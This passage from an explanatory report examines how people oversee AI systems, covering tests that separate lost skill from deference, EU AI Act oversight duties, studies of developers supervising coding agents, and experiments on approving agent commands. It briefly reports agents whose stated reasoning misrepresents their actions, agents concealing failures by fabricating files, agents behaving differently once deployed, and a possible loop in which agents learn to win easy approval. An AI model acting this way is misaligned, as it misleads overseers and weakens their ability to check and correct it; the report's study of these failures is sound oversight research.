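The participants then designed interfaces on paper. One group wanted a "Board of Shame" for sharing students' funniest answers with other tutors. Faas and colleagues combined the participants' ideas with research on what makes work satisfying, and came up with 12 design considerations. For example, an interface could mix question types for variety and show how a correction changes the overall results, so that overseers can see the effect of their work. It could also leave out the "accept" button for each test, because the button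 tempts people to grade everything again.

Some of these ideas could make oversight more pleasant but less effective. Participants suggested starting with the answers the AI was least confident about, which would leave its confident mistakes unchecked. They also liked checking the easiest or most fun answers, but there is no reason to expect the errors to be among them. Faas and colleagues note that a human-like AI might help overseers feel connected but could also bias them. They did not test whether any of the designs helped people find more errors.

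One psychologist in the workshops said it was hard to focus on overseeing the system because participants had so little information about it, and suggested that this was why they slipped back into grading. In this case, opacity seems to have led people to redo the AI's work rather than stop trying.

### Telling lost skill from deference

Lost skill and deference need different remedies, so an employer has to know which problem it has. Gan and Gan propose a set of tests that could separate the two. The tests measure how well people find errors in new cases with and without the automated checker, and how well the checker does alone on the same cases.

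The tests use a standard measure of how well someone tells errors from correct work:

*d*′ = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of correct cases wrongly flagged)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Counting false alarms matters because a person who rejected everything would catch every error. If people and the checker contribute independent evidence, the squared *d*′ of people using the checker should equal the squared *d*′ of people working alone plus the squared *d*′ of the checker.

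Suppose that without the checker, a team catches 50% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct cases. Its *d*′ is 1.645, and the square of that is 2.71. In Gan and Gan's example, the checker's squared *d*′ is 6.25. The two squares add up to 8.96, so the team should catch 91% of errors with the checker on. The two later results below are invented.

| Result | Errors caught without the checker | Errors caught with it | Likely problem |
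|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 91% | None |
| A year later, first possibility | 33% | 87% | Lost skill |
| A year later, second possibility | 50% | 87% | The team no longer makes full use of the checker's evidence, perhaps because it defers to the checker |

Performance with the checker on is the same in both later cases, so only the unaided test shows which problem the team has. Deference could explain the second result, but so could people and the checker relying on the same evidence, since their scores would then not add together. Scoring the checker alone also shows when it has become less reliable, because its score on current work falls.

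The tests need many cases. With 100 errors and 100 correct cases, the standard error of *d*′ is about 0.25. In the table, *d*′ falls by about 0.45 as skill is lost, so two tests of that size could easily miss the loss. Using 400 correct cases would cut the standard error to about 0.16, and employers could also pool results from several teams.

An announced test measures skill but not everyday attention, because it shows what people can do when they are trying. Planting errors in normal work would help measure attention. A team that caught half of the errors in the test but far fewer similar ones in normal work would have an attention problem. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a warning sign that takes less effort to monitor, which is review times falling while approval rates stay the same. However, reviewers also get faster with experience.

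Gan and Gan propose introducing a checker to teams in random order, testing everyone repeatedly, and giving a randomly chosen group extra training. This would show whether the checker causes unaided performance to fall and whether the extra training prevents it. They have not yet tried these tests on real overseers.

### Where the evidence is thin

| Measure | What it mainly protects | Evidence so far |
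|---|---|---|
| Minimum practice | Skill | Recent practice predicts precise flying, but the rules themselves lack a controlled test |
| Deciding first | Attention, and probably skill | Single sessions, with mixed results |
| Planted errors | Attention | Indirect support from a laboratory experiment |
| Simulator training | Skill | Good results for specific medical skills, but doubts about unexpected events |
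| Rotation | Skill and attention | Three years in Japan and several months in Poland, with conflicting results |
| Accountability and bonuses | Motivation | Laboratory and online experiments |
| Variety and feedback | Motivation | Workshops that did not measure error detection |
| Teaching people how the system works | Understanding, which reduces opacity in practice | Accident reviews in aviation |

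Only the last measure deals with opacity directly, and it works only for systems that someone can understand. The others could still help people oversee an opaque system, because they preserve ways to catch errors without understanding its reasons.

Of these measures, researchers have studied only rotation over months or years in people overseeing AI, and they did so by accident. They could test the others with simple trials. For example, a hospital could randomly assign half of its radiologists to read some scans without AI each week, then test all of its radiologists without AI after a year.

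### The cost of practising without AI

The obvious objection to such a trial, and to any unaided practice, is that it makes work less accurate today. In the colonoscopy trials that Zhou summarised, detection software raised the adenoma detection rate by 8 percentage points. If a clinic switched the software off for one procedure in ten, its overall rate would fall by about 0.8 percentage points, so doctors would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients per thousand.

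The benefit could easily be smaller. Suppose that the software is unavailable for 5% of procedures, and that without practice doctors lose the 6 percentage points that the Polish clinics lost. The average loss from declining skill would then be 0.3 percentage points across all procedures. This estimate leaves out the adenomas that the software misses when it is on, which a less skilled doctor is also more likely to miss, but the benefits of practice don't automatically outweigh its drawbacks.

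People can practise without withholding the AI from anyone. Doctors can search recorded videos for adenomas or use a simulator. They can also inspect each part of the bowel first and then let the software show them what they missed. This would take longer, but the patient would still benefit from the software and the doctor would get immediate feedback. Gan and Gan argue more generally that people can preserve a skill without keeping every task through which they learned it, as long as someone checks that the substitute works.

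Another reply is that organisations should not judge by averages when a failure could be catastrophic. Gan and Gan calculate what it would cost an organisation to guarantee that its staff could always detect at least half of errors if the checker failed. With the two weaker checkers in their example, the guarantee costs nothing extra, because the organisation already keeps enough skill. With the best checker, it raises total costs by about 15%. Whether that is worth paying depends on what else the organisation can do when the checker fails. The case for paying is stronger for pilots, who cannot postpone a landing for long, than for a clinic that can postpone a routine colonoscopy until the software works again.

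## Human oversight of AI that people cannot follow

US regulators tell airlines and nuclear plants how much practice their overseers need. The European Union's AI Act instead lists what overseers of high-risk AI must be able to do, and leaves companies to make sure they can. People already struggled to exercise these abilities when the automation was an autopilot or a box drawn on a video. They may struggle more with AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks by themselves, for instance by editing files and running commands.

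### What European law requires, and from when

The European Commission's *Article 14* page states that developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. The design must also help them "to remain aware" of automation bias. The Commission's *Article 26* page adds that organisations using these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

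Neither article requires overseers to understand why a system made a particular recommendation, so an opaque system could probably comply as long as its overseers know where it tends to fail and what its output means. Many systems would fail a rule that did require this understanding, because people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, as the European Commission's *AI Act* page acknowledges.

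People can also be aware of automation bias and still fail to resist it. Physicians who had taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice. Article 26 requires overseers to be competent but doesn't require a minimum amount of practice or a test of unaided performance, so a hospital could comply at first and later fall short without noticing. Neither article deals directly with motivation, which Sterz and colleagues consider essential.

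Neither article applies yet, because an amending law, described on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as sorting job applications, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* page gives the same dates for the duties of organisations that use AI. Detection software for colonoscopy is a medical device, so the later date probably applies to it.

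Organisations that develop or use AI already have one related duty, which concerns their staff's AI literacy. When the duty took effect in February 2025, they had to ensure that literacy, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now requires them only to take measures that support it. Technical standards for high-risk systems are also late. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management, so companies have no official standard for effective oversight.

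Most evidence about overseeing agents comes from software development, much of which the Act's oversight rules will probably not cover. A developer whose agent builds an ordinary shopping website is probably not using a high-risk system.

### Why agents are harder to follow

The overseer of an AI agent has more to follow than a pilot, who watches a fairly small set of instruments. Mitchell and colleagues list the agent's plan, the tools it uses and the settings it gives them, its exchanges with other programs, the text it generates while working, and the content it produces. The agent generates all this faster than a person can read it, so the record as a whole is opaque in practice, even though each line may be clear.

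Overseers who read only an agent's explanation risk being misled. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' stated reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions, and other research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files. An autopilot's display can confuse a pilot, but it doesn't generate a plausible false account of the flight.

The overseer may also know less than the system. The lung radiologists knew what a nodule looks like, so they could settle a doubtful mark by looking at the scan again. But a developer who reviews code in an unfamiliar programming language may be unable to judge it, even though they can see every line.

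The overseer of an agent is often also its user. A developer who stops an agent delays her own work, whereas an airport screener gains nothing by letting a dangerous bag through.

### How developers supervise coding agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. All used coding agents at work at least once a week, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

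The developers did much of their supervising before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things it must not delete, agreed a plan with it and divided the job into pieces small enough to test. Hardly any of them watched it work. Those who looked at its reasoning mostly skimmed it, and one said that the agent wrongly explained its own actions about 10% of the time, yet sounded very confident. Developers who noticed a mistake partway through found they could not reliably correct the agent. One preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

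Most of the checking came afterwards, and developers relied on four shortcuts.

| Shortcut | When it would fail |
|---|---|
| Judging the work by the agent's plan | The agent departs from the plan |
| Treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct | The tests leave out something important |
| Skimming the code, the agent's reasons or its summary of changes | The error is in a detail |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The developer cannot recognise the error |

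Only the last shortcut depends on the developer's lack of understanding, since the other three save time even for someone who could follow every line. One developer read every line of a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, found that it looked legitimate, and released it. This developer was still trying to check the code, but may have known too little for the effort to be worthwhile. Another gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when they agreed. People judging used-car prices similarly assumed that one AI was more likely to be right when its two verdicts agreed, but it was not.

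Developers also checked more when errors mattered more. One was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration, while another read and approved every line of code for serious projects. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. This fits the idea that people weigh the value of a check against the effort it takes, though someone who overestimates how reliable a shortcut is will still check too little.

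Several developers found code harder to understand when they had not written it. One spent a long time trying to change something as small as a font size. That developer was unfamiliar with the program, which is different from losing the ability to program.

The interviews did not measure how many errors the developers missed by taking these shortcuts. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, so a quick look at the result was probably safer than it would be after hours of agent work.

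### Approving without reading

Some coding agents ask for permission before running a command. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone does not show that they are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were harmless.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. They may just want something different, so the two rates do not measure the same kind of vigilance. But people evidently do say no when they have a view on the question.

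An experiment by Anthropic provides better evidence of inattention. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

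The published figures also show how far the testers and the automated check overlapped.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers to the automated check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed. They caught six, so they were especially likely to miss the commands that the check also missed.

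Repetition is a more plausible explanation than deskilling or opacity, which are both unlikely. Professional testers do not forget within a session what a dangerous command looks like, and they could read the command on the screen. However, testers who reached 50 requests may also have differed from those who saw the dangerous command earlier.

The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers are at work. Anthropic published the results to support a change to its own product, and did not report how often the automated check blocked harmless commands in the experiment. Without this, the comparison is incomplete, because a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Gomes and McPeak, writing for the coding-tool company Cursor, also say that people stop reading carefully after enough requests, but they give no numbers.

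Many users opt out of the requests. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point bypassed them or told the software to stop asking about a type of command, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the requests bypassed. These users may still be supervising the software. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes another Anthropic study, in which new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions and experienced users did so more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupted the agent more often. They may have learned to watch for signs of trouble instead of approving each step, or they may have given it harder tasks that went wrong more often.

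In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default, while still advising people to review high-stakes changes themselves. The change relieves people of a task they did badly but leaves them with the rare and difficult cases, the arrangement Bainbridge warned about in 1983.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their case combines familiar worries about attention and skill with a new one about how developers train AI. It has five main steps:

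1. Reviewing an agent's work for long periods wears down the overseer's attention.
2. The agent does the underlying task, so the overseer's skill and judgement fade.
3. A tired or less skilled overseer approves more bad work.
4. Developers use those approvals to train the next agent, which becomes better at winning approval.
5. The new agent's work is easier to approve without thinking, so scrutiny weakens further.

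The evidence is much stronger for the start of this sequence than for the end.

| Step | Direct evidence from people overseeing agents | Closest evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Attention falls | Testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session | Pilots monitoring a flight missed a quarter of their callouts |
| Skill fades | None from repeated tests of unaided performance | Colonoscopy studies conflict, and programmers learned less about a new library with AI |
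| More bad work gets through | Later requests in the testers' sessions, for attention only | More experienced radiologists followed fewer wrong suggestions |
| Training rewards easy approval | None from deployed agents | Users prefer chatbots that agree with them |
| Scrutiny weakens further | None | Medical students accepted more wrong diagnoses when the AI gave reasons |

Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential". It could arise even with a well-meaning developer, as long as the developer treats approval as a sign of good work. Researchers could test it by training one agent on approvals from the start of reviewers' sessions and an otherwise identical agent on approvals from the end. Rested reviewers would then look for errors in both agents' work. If the loop is real, they should miss more of the second agent's errors.

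The claim that overseeing AI erodes people's skill is often stated more confidently than the evidence supports. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings that people who write essays with a language model show reduced brain connectivity, but writing an essay isn't oversight. Delegation is more likely than oversight to cause any loss of skill. A developer who reads every line of an agent's code practices reading code, though not writing it, while one who approves the code unread practices neither.

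One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise partway through a plan. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. Their first point is convincing, but the behaviour of experienced Claude Code users suggests that some adaptation is possible.

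Another objection is that better explanations would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that they would help, but point out that reading an explanation takes the same attention that long sessions wear down. An agent that explained every action clearly could therefore still exhaust its overseer. On this account, opacity makes oversight harder but is not the main cause of the decline.

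### Proofs that nobody needs to follow

In mathematics, people can sometimes trust an AI's result without following how the AI reached it. In a computer-checked proof, a human or an AI writes each step in a formal language such as Lean, and a program verifies that every step follows from the rules of logic. The proof may be far too long for anyone to read, but if the program accepts it, the formal statement is true. This check doesn't depend on a mathematician staying attentive through the whole proof.

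Someone must still judge whether the formal statement says what people meant. Take the claim that there are infinitely many pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. One way to write it is

for every number *N*, there is a *p* > *N* such that *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime

If the author leaves out the condition *p* > *N*, the statement requires only that some such pair exists, and 3 and 5 are enough to prove it. The program would correctly accept the proof, but the result would be trivial. A theorem whose assumptions contradict each other is just as worthless, because anything follows from a contradiction.

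Checking that a formal statement matches the intended theorem usually takes far less work than checking the proof, but it can still take expertise. A good school student could compare the formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem with the original claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, includes 26 exceptional groups, and a reader has to know enough to tell whether the formal definitions describe the right ones.

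One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues imagined a similar approach to software, in which people could treat the code as a black box and never look at it if the tests captured everything the product's designer wanted. Tests are weaker than proofs because they usually try only some of the possible inputs. Many tasks also have no complete specification to test against. For example, a doctor cannot write down a formal statement that is true exactly when a diagnosis is right.

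Mathematics will also still need people who can judge formal statements. If AI made an academic career look hopeless and many young mathematicians left, the field could lose expertise without any individual becoming less skilled. This would be closer to never-skilling across a profession, since the people who would have become experts would never finish learning. AI that explained every proof clearly could reduce their job prospects as much as opaque AI could.

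### Arguing with the AI

Outside mathematics, overseers seldom have a program that can determine whether an answer is right. One response is to make AI systems more transparent. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Critical Engagement* that transparency lets doctors examine an AI's recommendation much as they would a colleague's.

In one hypothetical case, a doctor prefers one treatment while the AI recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. The doctor looks into this, discovers a genetic risk she had overlooked and changes her mind. She can use what she learned with later patients. If the AI gives no reasons but is known to be more accurate than doctors, keeping to her own choice is probably worse for the patient, but deferring means abandoning her judgement without knowing what was wrong with it.

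Lim and colleagues think this kind of engagement could also counter deskilling and automation bias. The experiments offer limited support for this. People learned little from explanations that came with recommendations, and medical students abandoned correct diagnoses more often when wrong advice included an explanation.

Lim and colleagues have a partial answer, because they count an explanation as transparent only if it closely matches how the system actually worked. They compare an AI built to produce plausible justifications to a skilled speaker who can defend any conclusion. Some of the explanations in the experiments may have been plausible justifications of this sort. But this answer has a drawback, since they accept that faithful explanations may be impossible for the models most worth using. They therefore treat transparency as one advantage to weigh against others, such as accuracy,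 rather than a requirement.

### Trained judgement

Wood and Rebera trust the overseer more. They argue that people with good character and well-trained judgement can use an opaque system responsibly if they know enough about what it does. In their main example, a military targeting system may correctly identify an enemy combatant, while a soldier notices something about the situation that makes an attack wrong. They think no set of rules can capture this ability, because if one could, engineers would probably have built it into the machine.

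This is a good reason to keep people involved in deciding whether an action is right, but a weaker reason to rely on them to check a hidden calculation. A doctor's character does not help them notice that a patient's 12% risk score should have been 20%. Experience offers some protection, but even the most experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions.

If people develop judgement by making decisions and seeing the results, a job that consists of approving an AI's decisions may not give them much of it. Wood and Rebera could reply that training can provide the missing experience, as it already does for soldiers. That is plausible, but judgement is hard to test because no rule can describe it, so an employer might not know when an overseer had lost it.

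### A good record as a substitute for reasons

Perhaps people don't need to follow an AI system's reasoning if the system has proved reliable. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already works this way. Doctors have prescribed lithium for decades without fully understanding why it helps, because studies showed that it does. Lim and colleagues accept that people can establish an opaque system's accuracy by comparing enough of its outputs with known results.

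The argument works well for frequent errors in a stable task, such as reading a standard type of scan. Rare disasters are much harder to rule out. If a system completes *n* representative and independent tasks without a failure, then with 95% confidence

failure rate < 3/*n* (approximately)

To show that an agent takes a catastrophic action in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks, a company would need to run about 300,000 tasks without such an action. It might have to repeat much of this testing whenever the developer retrained the agent. The tasks would also have to resemble those the agent meets in use. Even then, agents may behave differently once deployed, as Dhanorkar and colleagues note, whereas a drug such as lithium does not act differently because it is being tested.

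Relying on an AI system's track record still requires human skill. Someone has to decide which answers in the test are correct and notice when the system's work has changed. A company could assign both jobs to a few specialists instead of every user. That would make it easier to keep them in practice, but would leave ordinary users poorly prepared to catch errors the specialists missed.

### When the safeguard exists only on paper

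The policy researcher Ben Green doubts that requiring human oversight makes people safer. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people cannot do what most of them demand. In his view, the policies therefore cause harm by giving governments false confidence to adopt flawed systems and by letting agencies and suppliers shift the blame for errors onto the human overseer.

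A company whose staff answer Claude Code's permission requests could truthfully say that a person approved every command, even though people in the experiment approved 86% of the dangerous commands. Anyone who relied on that assurance would be worse off than someone who knew that nobody was checking and took other precautions.

A defender of oversight rules could reply that poor checking still catches some errors, and that someone needs the authority to stop a system when it clearly fails. People may check well at one stage and badly at another. The same software users who approve almost every command reject many plans, so an organisation could ask them to review plans and leave routine commands to an automated check.

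Green proposes that a government agency should have to justify its use of an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, then obtain public approval before adopting it. The AI Act requires less, but regulators could ask for similar evidence under its requirement that people can "effectively" oversee a system. For example, a hospital could show how many planted errors its doctors catch during normal work, and how well they perform with the software off. If they caught very few errors, the hospital could not reasonably count their approval as protection for patients. It could redesign the job, add another safeguard or decide not to use the system.
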